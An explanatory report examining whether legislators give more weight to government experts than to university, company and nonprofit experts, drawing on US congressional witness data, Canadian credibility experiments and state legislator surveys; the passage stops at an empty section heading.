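# Do policymakers give more weight to government experts than to experts in companies, universities and nonprofits?

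## What the question asks and how weight can be measured

Legislators vote on drug prices, power lines, bank rules and weapons. Nobody knows all of these subjects well, so legislators depend on experts in each. Some of these experts work for the government, in ministries, regulators, public laboratories and legislatures' own research offices. Others work for companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Political scientists have written a good deal about how experts reach policymakers, but much less about whether policymakers listen more to an expert *because* she works for the government. "Policymakers" here means elected legislators, their aides, and the officials who take part in making laws, rules or policy. The answer matters to any specialist choosing where to work, including an AI safety researcher who wonders whether legislators would listen to her more if she took a government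 post.

### Four meanings of weight

In an invented example, a committee is considering a bill that would let small towns test their drinking water for lead with a cheap kit instead of sending samples to a laboratory. Four witnesses all tell the committee that the kit misses about a third of contaminated samples. They are a scientist at the environment agency, a researcher at a company that sells laboratory equipment, a chemistry professor, and an analyst at a nonprofit that campaigns for clean water.

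The committee invited the agency scientist first because her agency would run the program, and she gets most of the questions. But the majority on the committee opposes the president, and several members assume that she is repeating the administration's line. Everyone thinks the professor is honest and well informed, but he changes no votes. The company researcher has an obvious stake in the answer, and members say afterwards that they did not trust her, although two of them now doubt the kit. The nonprofit analyst was invited only because the minority party asked for him. Hardly anyone speaks to him, but the committee's report includes his figure.

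All four experts had weight, but of different kinds. *Access* means that a policymaker invites or admits an expert to provide information. The agency scientist had the most access, which researchers can count from witness lists. *Credibility* is how knowledgeable and trustworthy a policymaker judges a source to be. Researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings, and the professor rated highest. *Persuasion* is a change in a policymaker's belief or position that a message causes. The company researcher persuaded two members, but an observer could establish that only by knowing what they would have thought without her. *Use* is a visible trace of expert information in a report, rule, law or decision, such as the analyst's figure.

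Access, use and persuasion often do not go together, so a researcher cannot measure one and infer the rest. Policymakers can hear from an expert without using what the expert says. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the US Congress's own research staff, notes that no rule obliges a committee to draft legislation from the testimony it hears. Policymakers can also use evidence that did not persuade them. Oliver and Pearce (2023), in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, list solving a problem, strengthening an argument and undermining an opponent among the uses of knowledge. A legislator who cites a study to defend a position she already held has used it without being persuaded by it.

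Some direct evidence suggests that policymakers can find one source more credible than another without being more persuaded by it. In *Unreliable yet influential?*, the political scientist Daniel Cruz surveyed about 300 Chilean politicians, who rated interest groups as less trustworthy than academics or a government agency. When they then read short policy briefs, however, their opinion of the policy did not differ detectably with the source of the criticism in the brief. A sample of 300 could easily miss a modest difference, and Cruz acknowledges that the source labels may have been too subtle to notice. Still, the result is a reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of influence. *How Research Affects Policy*, an economics paper on political leaders and program evaluations, similarly distinguishes between whether leaders value research, whether it changes their beliefs, and whether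 they then implement different policies.

### Government experts and outside experts

Here, a government expert is a specialist who works for a public body and speaks in that role. Most work in executive agencies, the departments and regulators that carry out policy under a president or prime minister. Career officials in these agencies keep their posts when the governing party changes, while political appointees owe their posts to the governing party and normally leave with it. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, points out that in the United States appointees manage the career staff, so legislators cannot always separate the two in practice. A career chemist, for example, may have a firm view of the test kit and still have to speak for an agency whose head disagrees.

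The American version of this distinction has also changed recently. A final rule from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM 2026), which took effect on March 9, 2026, lets the government move career posts that influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies must still fill these posts on a nonpartisan basis, but they can dismiss their holders at will, without the usual procedures and appeals. The same rule keeps an older category, Schedule C, exclusively for political appointments. The new category is for posts that do not normally change hands when a new president arrives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*. Their holders therefore still count as career officials, but with much weaker job protection than career status used to imply.

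Legislative support agencies are nonpartisan bodies that work for the legislature, not the executive. Congress set up the US Congressional Budget Office under a 1974 law, and the Congressional Budget Office (2026) describes its work as an alternative to the information that the president's budget office and other executive agencies supply. It hires without regard to party, testifies at hearings, and makes no policy recommendations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs. By its own account, Congress requests or mandates almost all of its work but does not dictate its findings. GAO also lends staff to committees for up to a year at a time. These are the agencies' own descriptions, but they do answer to the legislature rather than the executive. Ban and colleagues classify congressional witnesses by employer, with the Congressional Budget Office under "congressional"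 and the Department of Defense under "bureaucrat". A finding about "government experts" that merged the two categories could hide opposite results.

Members of official advisory committees are harder to classify as government or outside experts. Oliver and Pearce define science advice to include advisory committees and boards as well as specific roles inside government. A professor on such a committee has an official role and a university salary. If legislators listen to her, it may be because of the appointment, the professorship, or the record that earned her both.

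Outside experts work for companies, universities, think tanks or advocacy groups. A company researcher speaks for an employer with money at stake. An advocacy group promotes a cause or represents its members. Think tanks publish policy research, some with an ideological leaning, and universities employ people whose jobs do not usually depend on the outcome of a bill. "Nonprofit" is a poor category because it can cover a campaign group, a think tank and a private university. Ban and colleagues use 18 types of affiliation, which is detailed for the field, but they still put think tanks and universities together. Public servants may see those two quite differently. The political scientist Carey Doberstein ran an experiment with staff of the British Columbia public service, and UBC Okanagan's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) reports that many of them gave a study more credibility when it appeared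 to come from a university than from a think tank or advocacy group.

Information also passes between government and outside experts before it reaches policymakers. The Congressional Budget Office consults professors, think-tank analysts and industry representatives when it prepares its estimates. A legislator who trusts an estimate is relying partly on these outside experts and may never know who they are.

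### How a committee hearing works

Much of the evidence on access comes from hearings of the US Congress, where witnesses need a committee's invitation to testify. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and then the chair usually sends a formal letter, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, has the final say on most witnesses. The minority can demand at least one day with its own witnesses but rarely has to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), this rule serves mainly as a backstop while the two sides negotiate. Witnesses submit written testimony, make a statement and take questions, either alone or on a panel. By custom, high-ranking executive officials often go first. Most people welcome an invitation, but the committee can subpoena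 those who decline. House rules require only witnesses who appear in a nongovernmental capacity to file a curriculum vitae and disclose recent federal grants, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) notes.

An invitation is therefore weak evidence of respect. A committee may want a range of views or only one, and a chair who already supports a bill has good reason to invite people who will praise it. The agency scientist in the water case might have been invited because the chair values her knowledge, or because he wants her on record before he attacks her agency.

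### Separating the speaker from the message

To say that a government post gives an expert more weight is to make a claim about what would happen if the same person said the same thing from a different job. The difference made by who says something, when what is said stays the same, is the *source effect*. A little notation shows why it is hard to observe. Let Y(speaker, message) stand for the average support for a bill among legislators who hear a given message from a given speaker. Someone who watches hearings can at best compare

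Y(agency, agency's message) − Y(professor, professor's message).

That comparison equals the sum of these two differences:

Y(agency, agency's message) − Y(professor, agency's message)

Y(professor, agency's message) − Y(professor, professor's message)

The upper line is the source effect, and the lower line is the effect of the professor saying something different. Both include the reaction to a professor who delivers the agency's testimony, which nobody observes in a real hearing. The notation also assumes that both speakers face the same legislators, but a committee that invites many officials may differ in its party majority or subject from one that invites many professors.

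An experiment can isolate the effect of the source's name. The researcher writes one text, puts the agency's name on some copies and the university's name on others, and randomly assigns the copies to policymakers. Because the text is identical and the two groups of readers are alike on average in party, experience and prior opinion, any systematic difference in their reactions comes from the label. Without random assignment, the researcher has to assume that she has measured and adjusted for everything else that differs. *When Do Sources Persuade?* (Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess, 2022) traces the design to work by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss in 1951.

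They also explain that randomizing a source's name shows whether the name matters on balance, but reveals little about why. If readers believe a claim more when it comes from the *New York Times* than from a personal blog, the cause could be the newspaper's credibility, its familiarity, or readers' sense that it is on their side politically. To separate credibility from the rest, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess invented a news outlet and randomly told people either that it had won an award for independence or that it had won a mock award for bad journalism. Their participants were members of the American public, not policymakers. The name of a government agency poses the same problem, because it may suggest expertise to one legislator and the president's party to another. An expert deciding whether to take a job at the agency may need to know only the overall effect, since she would acquire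 all of the name's associations.

Studies that aren't experiments face large confounders, which are differences between government and outside experts that could affect how much weight each gets even if policymakers don't care where experts work. One difference is that officials know different things, because they run the programs and hold the records. Ban and colleagues measured part of this difference by counting words associated with analysis in House hearing transcripts. Agency officials, along with witnesses from think tanks and universities, had the highest proportion of such words. Officials used roughly 32 more of them per hearing than ordinary citizens did, in testimony that averaged about 1,900 words. This is a crude measure of expertise, since a witness can sound analytical and be wrong. But if officials do bring better information, legislators could rely on them more for that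 reason alone, regardless of who employs them.

Officials also hold legal authority. The agency scientist's colleagues would write the rules for the test kit, so a legislator has reason to find out what they intend to do even if she thinks their chemistry is poor. Procedure gives legislative support agencies a similar advantage. The law requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. This is partly why its estimates appear throughout the legislative record, so counting them would overstate how much legislators admire the office.

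Congress holds oversight hearings to review how agencies carry out policy, and investigative hearings that usually involve allegations of wrongdoing. Officials appear at these hearings to answer for their agencies, so their presence is almost no evidence of whether anyone wants their advice. Researchers try to exclude these hearings. Ban and colleagues classify a hearing as oversight or investigative if its description contains words such as "oversight", "budget request" or "investigation", put nominations in a separate category, and count the rest as legislative. This method inevitably misclassifies some hearings, and the Congressional Research Service notes that members can also use a hearing on a bill for oversight.

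The experiments that avoid these problems seldom include a government source. Most compare academics with interest groups or, as Doberstein did, universities with think tanks and advocacy groups. Cruz's study is one of the few exceptions. In one of its three experiments, on nuclear energy, the same criticism came either from Chile's environmental agency or from Oceana, an environmental group. Studies without a government source can show whether policymakers discount experts who have an evident stake in the answer, but not where an agency scientist would rank.

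## Who is invited to testify

Congressional witness lists have included large numbers of government experts over many decades. Ban and colleagues built one of the largest collections of these lists, covering 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They sorted witnesses by type by matching each one's stated affiliation against a list of more than a million organizations. About 3 percent had no recorded affiliation. Researchers can use such lists to compare government and outside experts only on access.

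### How the seats divide

Over the whole period, Ban and colleagues found this division of seats:

| Affiliation | Share of witnesses (%) |
|---|---|
| Federal executive agencies | 25.0 |
| State and local government | 10.6 |
| Congress itself, including its support agencies | 9.8 |
| Membership associations | 9.4 |
| Corporations | 8.9 |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5 |
| Nonprofits | 7.5 |
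| Trade associations | 6.5 |
| Ten smaller types | 13.9 |

Congress hears nearly three times as many federal officials as corporate witnesses, and about three times as many as witnesses from think tanks and universities combined. Federal officials were the largest group throughout the period, although the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities gradually grew. The number of witnesses of every kind also fell sharply. The House heard 29,665 witnesses in the Congress of 1977–79, and by the end of the period Congress was hearing only about a fifth as many witnesses as at its peak.

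The officials' lead depends partly on the categories, which group federal agencies together but split outside experts into several groups. Corporations, think tanks, universities and nonprofits together have 24.8 percent of the seats, almost the same as the officials' share, and adding trade associations would put the outsiders ahead. The data record witnesses' employers rather than their expertise, so neither total is a count of experts. A cabinet secretary with no technical training counts as a federal official, and a chief executive counts as a corporate witness.

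Officials' lead does not seem to come only from hearings where Congress calls them in to account for their agencies. In House legislative hearings, which exclude oversight hearings as far as the researchers could identify them, officials made up an average of 34.8 percent of the panel, compared with 9.3 percent for think tanks and universities and 8.1 percent for corporations. The officials' figure is higher than in the table partly because it is an average over hearings, not witnesses. A hearing with only two witnesses, both officials, counts as much as a hearing with thirty witnesses, and officials tend to have a larger share of small panels.

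Who testifies also depends on the subject. Government officials dominate testimony to the House committees on armed services, foreign affairs, veterans' affairs and government operations. Business witnesses are more prominent at hearings of the committees on agriculture, banking, energy and commerce, and small business.

Officials also make up a larger share of witnesses before a committee takes up a particular bill. Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings that explored a subject without one. When there was a bill, the officials' share was 7.6 percentage points lower, and the share of think tanks and universities was 1.9 points lower. The share was about 3 points higher for membership associations, 2 for trade associations and 6 for witnesses from Congress itself. The researchers argue that committees look for analysis while they are still working out what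 to do, but once they have a bill, they want to know who will support it and who will object. If this is right, committees hear from government experts most often when members have the most to learn. However, some of the hearings without a bill may be reviews of an agency's work that the researchers' keyword filter missed.

### What officials bring to a hearing

Committees may want officials as witnesses because their testimony contains a lot of analysis, at least by the keyword measure that Ban and colleagues applied to transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016. The measure uses 134 word stems, including those of "estimate", "evidence", "cost" and "percent". Some stems came from a standard dictionary of words about reasoning, some came from an earlier study of how members of Congress ask for information, and the researchers added others. They compared types of witnesses while adjusting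 for the committee, the issue and the Congress.

To check the measure, two student assistants read 1,000 pairs of paragraphs and chose the more analytical paragraph in each pair. The ranking based on their choices had a correlation of 0.6 with the keyword scores. That is good enough to compare large groups, but the measure makes some obvious mistakes. One of the highest-scoring statements of any length was a witness's request for clarification: "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs". The full statistical model, which includes the witness's type, explains only about 15 percent of the variation in scores, so knowing that a witness works for an agency does little to predict how analytical her testimony will be.

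Officials and researchers also testify about different subjects. Ban and colleagues sorted testimony from House hearings on health using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. Officials spoke mainly about medical practice and about running and monitoring government programs. Witnesses from research institutions devoted the largest proportion of their testimony to research. A committee may therefore invite an official to a health hearing for something a professor can't provide, such as an account of how a program is going.

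### When the other party holds the White House

Ban and colleagues tested whether House committees invite officials only for their knowledge. If so, the president's party shouldn't matter much, because officials know as much the day after an election as they did the day before. They compared legislative hearings under divided government, when the House majority and the president belong to different parties, with hearings under unified government. They adjusted for the president, the committee, the issue, the number of witnesses and several other features of the hearing.

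Under divided government, officials' share of the panel was 2.6 percentage points lower. The share of think tanks and universities was about 2 points higher, and the share of witnesses from Congress itself was about 1 point higher. Corporations and nonprofits showed no clear change. Officials lost a modest 7.5 percent or so of their usual share, which is one fewer official in every four hearings, with roughly ten witnesses at each. They still had about a third of the seats on an average panel. Think tanks and universities gained more than 20 percent of their usual share, which was much smaller.

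The fall was concentrated on issues that the president cared about, as measured by how often the president raised them in State of the Union addresses. On these issues, the officials' share was about 2.9 points lower under divided government than under unified government. On other issues it was only 1.3 points lower, and the evidence that this gap differed from zero was weak. Much of the contrast comes from committees controlled by the president's own party, which invited extra officials to testify on the president's priorities.

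Which party controls the House seems to matter less than whether it is the president's party. Democratic and Republican majorities did not differ detectably in the share of witness seats they gave to officials. Adair (2022) coded the education of 2,147 congressional witnesses from 2001 to 2020 for a master's thesis, *The Role of Experts in Policymaking*, and similarly found that witnesses had much the same educational backgrounds under either party.

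So an official's access depends partly on the politics of her employer. Ban and colleagues explain this mainly as an attempt by committees to limit the president's influence over legislation. Under divided government, a chair could trust an agency's figures completely and still not want to give the president's side a public platform, so the result doesn't show that committees trust officials less. Committee staff could also get the same figures privately by phoning the agency, and witness lists wouldn't include the call.

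Officials may also become less useful as witnesses under divided government. Ban, Park and You (2022), in *Bureaucrats in Congress*, studied what federal officials said in hearings from 1961 to 2018. They had people judge samples of testimony and trained a program on those judgments. Officials gave significantly less analytical information under divided government, in both legislative and oversight hearings. Other witnesses showed no such drop, so a general decline in the quality of hearings is unlikely to be the cause. A committee that learns less from officials has a reason to invite fewer of them, even if it believes them.

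The researchers had expected political appointees to hold back more than career officials, because an appointee's job depends on the president. They found no significant difference in how much analytical information the two groups gave, which suggests that career status does not protect an expert from the effects of divided government. But the personnel records they used leave out the Department of Defense and other national security agencies, whose officials testify often.

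The estimate of the change in invitations also depends on only part of the 58 years of data. The statistical model adjusts for who is president, so it relies on comparing hearings within the same presidency. Only three presidents in the period faced both a friendly House and a hostile one: Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama. All three started with a friendly House and lost it later. Divided government therefore coincides with the later years of a presidency, when an administration may have fewer new proposals for its officials to explain. The share of think tanks and universities was also rising over the long run, which could account for part of their gain. The pattern across the president's priorities still supports a political explanation, but these limits reduce confidence in the exact figures.

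### When Congress closed its own technology office

The experts Congress employs can affect which outside experts it hears from. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, a legislative support agency that studied new technologies for committees. Its staff also helped committees make sense of scientific research and judge between experts who disagreed. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House eliminated the office's funding.

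It would be natural to expect that committees which lost their in-house experts would call in more professors to replace them. Ban and colleagues found the opposite. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period:

effect = (reliant committees after − reliant committees before) − (other committees after − other committees before)

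Subtracting the change in the other committees removes anything that affected all committees equally. The researchers counted the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space and Technology Committee as reliant on the office. These two committees requested 55 of its reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee requested one.

Before the closure, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities followed similar trends in the two groups of committees. In the next three Congresses, the reliant committees' share fell by 4.6, 1.7 and 3.7 percentage points relative to the others. The smallest of these falls was 24 percent of the average share before the closure, which was 7.3 percent. The reliant committees also had about two fewer witnesses per hearing relative to the others, but this difference was clear only in the first Congress after the closure.

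This finding rests on only two committees. If anything else happened to them in 1995 that did not happen to the others, the method would count its effect as part of the effect of the closure. Republicans had just taken control of the House for the first time in four decades, and the new chairs of these two committees may have wanted different hearings. The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty are also unreliable when only two units receive the treatment, so the very small p-values deserve little weight.

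The House cut committee staff sharply at the same time. This affected all committees, so the subtraction should remove the effect if the cuts hurt every committee equally. But finding a good toxicologist and preparing her to testify probably takes more work than inviting a trade association that already has a lobbyist nearby, so the cuts could have hurt the committees that needed scientists most. Ban and colleagues suggest that the staff cuts made the loss of the office's guidance worse, because committees had too few staff to make up for it. In 2019 the chair of the House science committee still said that "committee staff are not a replacement for OTA", as the office was known.

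If this explanation is right, government experts and outside experts do not always compete for attention. Experts in a legislative support agency may help outside experts get invited to testify by recommending them to committees. The witness list would then name a professor, for example, but not the government expert who recommended her.

An older analysis, published in 2014 by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, also counted the science committee's witnesses, from 2001 to 2012. The share from industry rose sharply under both parties. In the Congress of 2011–12, industry witnesses outnumbered every other type for the first time, while the share of independent academics fell to its lowest level. The data are old, and the group wanted the committee to hear more academics. The count also starts six years after the technology office closed, so it can't show whether the closure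 affected the trend. The group also found that the committee devoted more of its hearings to oversight, especially under divided government, and such a shift can change the mix of witnesses even if the committee's opinion of every group stays the same.

### New subjects and familiar ones

Government experts seem to have less of an advantage when a subject is new to Congress. The evidence comes from Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, an unpublished draft on congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021. Dye asks why committees invite academics at all, since academics write in technical language and take a long time to produce their work, while agencies and think tanks tailor theirs to policymakers.

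He argues that academics are more likely to have studied a problem before politicians became interested in it. Universities reward researchers for original work that other researchers admire, whether or not any legislator wants it. An agency depends on political support for its budget, so it has less reason to invest in a subject that may never reach the agenda. When a problem first comes up, professors may be almost the only people who know much about it. As Congress returns to the problem, agencies and think tanks build up expertise that is easier to use, and the academics lose their advantage.

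To test this, Dye needed a measure of how new a hearing's subject was. He used short written summaries of the hearings and compared each one with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. One of his measures counts words that had never appeared before, as "blockchain" once hadn't in hearings on finance. Another records how often the words in a summary had come up in the past. For the third, he used a language model to turn each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. He defined

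novelty = 1 − cos(v, m),

where v is the vector of the hearing's summary and m is the average vector of hearings on the same topic in the previous five Congresses. The cosine is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a hearing that resembles its predecessors has a novelty near 0.

He counted only academics who worked as researchers at major research universities, leaving out university presidents and deans. These researchers appeared at 21 percent of hearings and made up 18 percent of the panel when they did, or about 4 percent of the seats on an average panel. On all three measures, their share was larger when the subject was newer. Their predicted share was about six percentage points higher for a fairly new subject (one standard deviation above average novelty) than for a fairly familiar one (one standard deviation below). That prediction is for science and technology hearings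 in the House science committee, so the typical difference across Congress could well be smaller.

Executive agencies and think tanks, by contrast, made up smaller shares of the panel on newer subjects. Legislative support agencies did too, but the result was statistically clear only on the vector measure. Committees facing an unfamiliar subject therefore don't seem to want more experts of every kind.

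The result also shows a weakness in the study of divided government, which groups think tanks with universities. If a subject's novelty affects the two groups in opposite ways, divided government may also affect them differently. The gain of about 2 points could have gone mostly to professors or mostly to think-tank analysts. A chair who wants a friendly witness to criticize the president might find one more easily at a think tank.

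Dye's findings have other possible explanations. The summaries include what the witnesses talked about, so if academics use unusual words, their presence alone could make a hearing look new. Familiar subjects are also the ones with established programs, and committees regularly ask the officials who run these programs how they are going. Dye adjusts for whether a hearing concerned oversight, funding or a specific bill, which should remove some of this effect but probably not all of it. His theory about what agencies choose to study may be right, but the data would look similar if agencies had no program to report on yet for new subjects.

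### Profession and employer

An economist at the Federal Reserve and an economist at a university may have the same training. A committee may invite the Fed economist because she works for the government, because she is an economist, or both. Data that classify witnesses only by employer can't be used to separate these reasons.

Maher, Seguin and colleagues (2020), in *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, sorted witnesses by training instead. They searched 879,960 testimonies and found 15,506, about 1.8 percent, by people with advanced degrees in anthropology, economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Economists testified more than four times as often as political scientists and more than ten times as often as sociologists. They were also the most common of the five professions among witnesses from government, from business and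 from universities.

This makes it harder to attribute an expert's access to a government post. If committees mainly want economists, an economist could be invited more often than a sociologist whether they work for a government agency, a university or a company. Social scientists who testified also increasingly came from think tanks, particularly in the twenty-first century. The data can't show how much each type of employer adds to an expert's access, partly because Maher and colleagues searched the full witness lists of only six government bodies and so probably missed some social scientists in other agencies. They also say their data can't show how Congress used the testimony or whether it had any influence.

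### Witnesses in the British Parliament

Other parliaments choose witnesses differently, so the American figures may not apply to them. Pedersen, Halpin and Rasmussen compared several parliaments in *Who Gives Evidence to Parliamentary Committees* and found that the procedures for calling witnesses and the committees' agendas affected who appeared. In the UK House of Commons, select committees do most of the work of taking evidence. These are cross-party groups, usually of 11 members, that examine the work of government departments. Separate committees go through bills line by line.

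*Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament* (Geddes, 2018) counted 3,225 witnesses at 1,238 committee sessions in 2013–14. Geddes also spent 14 weeks in the Commons office that supports the committees and interviewed members and staff. Committees relied heavily on charities and campaign groups, business and trade associations, and professional associations. About three-quarters of the witnesses were men, and most came from London and the south of England. *Parliamentary select committees* (Berry and Kippin) covers 583 witnesses at 167 sessions across both houses of Parliament in a single month in late 2013. According to Berry and Kippin, committees call witnesses to hold ministers and officials to account and to gather evidence from experts and interested groups outside government.

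So British officials are often called to testify because they have something to answer for. In November 2011, members of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, were so unhappy with a civil servant's answers that they made him swear an oath to tell the truth. Geddes cites the case to show how prominent these hearings have become. A count of witnesses would include him as one more government witness, although the committee evidently doubted what he was saying.

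Committees may also have little ability to judge what witnesses tell them. PSA Parliaments' *Effective Commons committees* (2018) describes calling witnesses as a weak and old-fashioned way of gathering information, because committees lack the staff and expertise to assess competing claims properly. PSA Parliaments' *What does evidence mean to MPs and officials* (2020) reports that people often see hearings as a "theatrical performance", which pushes witnesses to present their evidence in a way that suits politicians. Committees also invite people for reasons other than expertise. According to the University of Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science, a further study by Geddes, from a 2021–22 fellowship, found growing emphasis on witnesses' personal experience and on how well they represent society.

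### A seat at the table

Testifying still gives experts opportunities to inform policymakers that uninvited experts miss. Members of Parliament told Geddes that committee work taught them about policy, and one new member called it "a good education to me". Dye notes that even when members of Congress use a hearing to make speeches, their staff read the testimony beforehand and prepare questions about it. The testimony also goes into the public record, where other policymakers and journalists can find it.

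But even if one only cares about access, a large share of the seats does not mean that a government post improves an expert's chance of getting one. The share of witnesses who work for the government is

P(works for government | invited).

An expert choosing between jobs would want to compare

P(invited | works for government) with P(invited | works elsewhere).

Government experts can make up most of the witnesses even if each one is less likely to be invited than a professor. Suppose that 1,000 specialists in drinking water work for federal agencies and 100 work at universities. Over ten years, committees invite 25 of the agency specialists and 8 of the professors. The agency specialists then make up about three-quarters of the witnesses, but their chance of being invited is 2.5 percent, compared with 8 percent for the professors. These numbers are invented, and the real rates might favor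 agency specialists. To find out, researchers would need to know how many specialists in each kind of job a committee could have invited, and witness counts don't include that information.

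## How policymakers rate experts from different organisations

Researchers study how credible policymakers find different experts either by asking them to rate kinds of sources or by running experiments in which they reveal their opinions without realizing it. In surveys that cover both universities and government agencies, policymakers tend to rate universities highest and government agencies above companies and advocacy groups. But the order can be quite different when researchers ask policymakers whom they would go to for information.

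### The same study under another name

The best experimental evidence comes from Canadian officials. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) asked policy analysts in the British Columbia public service to read excerpts from research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets a couple pay less tax by shifting income from the higher earner to the lower earner. Analysts like these prepare briefings for senior officials and elected politicians, so research they dismiss may never reach them.

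The excerpts came from real publications by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups that do research. Half of the analysts saw the true authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein randomly switched the names but left the text unchanged. Everyone rated each article as very credible, somewhat credible, somewhat not credible or not credible at all. The difference between the two halves' ratings therefore measures how the named source affected an article's credibility, but not whether it affected anyone's opinion of the minimum wage.

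Doberstein illustrates the size of the effect with two of the articles. One was a study by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, of what would happen if British Columbia raised its minimum wage. When analysts saw the institute's name on it, it had the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage articles. When they thought University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds that they would choose a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300 percent. The other article was by University of Toronto economists, and analysts who knew this rated it very highly. When it was attributed to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68 percent.

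Changes in odds sound more dramatic than changes in percentages. If p is the share of readers who put an article in a given category or a higher one, then

odds = p / (1 − p).

A 300 percent increase in the odds multiplies them by 4, and a 68 percent decrease multiplies them by 0.32. If 40 percent of analysts would call the Fraser Institute study at least somewhat credible under its real name, the odds are 0.67. Multiplying them by 4 gives 2.67, which corresponds to 73 percent of analysts. If 80 percent would say the same of the economists' article, putting the think tank's name on it would lower that to 56 percent. These starting percentages are invented, but the changes would be large from most starting points.

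The typical effect was probably smaller, since Doberstein says the differences were extraordinarily large only "at times". Overall, analysts rated academic research most credible, followed by research from think tanks and then research from advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress.

The result also held outside British Columbia. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016), a conference paper, reported on 701 policy analysts in four provincial governments. It found a "credibility bonus" for academic research and a "credibility penalty" for research from think tanks and advocacy groups, regardless of its content. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (Doberstein, 2017) repeated the experiment with further randomization in three more provinces (Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, according to UBC Okanagan) and confirmed the original findings. One province's politics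 are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although all of this work comes from one researcher and concerns two economic policies in one country.

It is harder to say whether the analysts were making a mistake. Doberstein thinks their skepticism is partly sensible, because many think tanks and advocacy groups always seem to reach conclusions that match their ideology. His original experiment also found that analysts gave much less credibility to the sources they saw as more ideological. A reader with only a short excerpt can't check the data, so the author's employer is evidence about whether to believe the result. But changing the label on the economists' article didn't make the article any worse. Doberstein also worries that analysts don't scrutinize academics enough, although academics have biases too and sometimes leave contradictory results unpublished. His experiments didn't measure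 how often each kind of source is wrong, which one would need to know to judge how large the penalty should be.

Doberstein lists no government agency among his sources, so his experiments don't show how analysts rate government experts. Analysts might give an agency scientist as much credibility as a professor if they think her agency is neutral, or as little as a think tank if they think it exists to defend the governing party's policies. They might also favor her simply because they work for a government themselves.

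### How state legislators rate government sources

Surveys are weaker evidence than experiments, but in some of them policymakers rate government alongside other organisations. *Uses of Research Evidence by State Legislators Who Prioritize Behavioral Health Issues* (2016) describes one of the clearest, a 2012 telephone survey of a random sample of US state legislators. The 862 who took part, a response rate of 46 percent, rated the reliability of eight sources of research from 1 (very unreliable) to 5 (very reliable).

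The published results separate the 125 legislators who named mental health or substance misuse as a priority from the 737 who didn't. Both groups put the eight sources in the same order. Weighting the two groups by their size gives these averages:

| Source of research | Average reliability rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Universities | 3.9 |
| Constituents | 3.5 |
| Other legislators | 3.4 |
| Government source | 3.3 |
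| Leaders of the legislator's own party group | 3.2 |
| Industry | 3.1 |
| Advocacy groups | 2.8 |
| Media | 2.2 |

On this evidence, a government expert would have more credibility than an analyst at an advocacy group, slightly more than a company researcher, and clearly less than a professor. The gap between universities and government is about five times that between government and industry. Individual legislators disagreed a good deal. Most ratings had a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1, so a difference of 0.1 between two averages barely predicts how any one legislator would compare the two sources. The Chilean politicians in Cruz's survey also rated interest groups below both academics and a government agency.

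The same legislators also rated how often they used different sources of research when making policy, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They used the legislature's own research bureaus most often, with an average rating of about 4.1. Contacting scientific researchers or experts for advice averaged only 2.9, although the legislators had rated universities as the most reliable source. *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use*, a study of state legislators and advocates who worked on cancer control, similarly found that legislators used legislative research organizations more often than advocates did, and that neither group contacted researchers or experts very often.

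Legislators may trust experts in legislative support agencies more than experts in executive agencies. *The Demand for and Supply of Technical Information and Analysis*, an article on state legislatures, reports that legislators and their staff usually see sources outside the legislature as biased. It also links reliance on these sources to a lack of professionalization, which usually means that a legislature has few staff and meets for only part of the year. A governor's environment department is outside the legislature, as a company is, so legislators could be suspicious of the department's chemist and still trust one in their own research office.

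### Whom legislators would ask

Universities do much worse when researchers ask legislators where they would go for help. In 2017, researchers asked 475 state legislators whom they would turn to for research on mental health or substance abuse before making a policy decision. Each legislator could choose up to three of nine options. The most common choices were advocacy organizations in the field (53 percent), legislative staff (51 percent) and the state's behavioral health agency (48 percent). Only 27 percent chose universities, and 11 percent chose industry.

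Universities ranked well ahead of government in the 2012 survey but well behind government agencies in the 2017 survey. Advocacy groups ranked near the bottom in 2012 and at the top in 2017. Part of the difference could come from the options, because the 2012 list had "advocacy groups" in general, while the 2017 list had organizations that specialized in behavioral health. The samples also differ, and only 16 percent of the legislators approached in 2017 took part. But the two results don't have to conflict, because a legislator with a vote next week may think a professor is the most reliable source in the state and still call the agency, which knows how many treatment beds there are and what another hundred would cost.

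If this is right, government experts have an advantage over professors because legislators expect government experts to know something relevant to their decision. Legislators may not think government experts are any more honest or better trained. Researchers who ask legislators only how reliable experts are will miss this advantage.

### Democrats and Republicans

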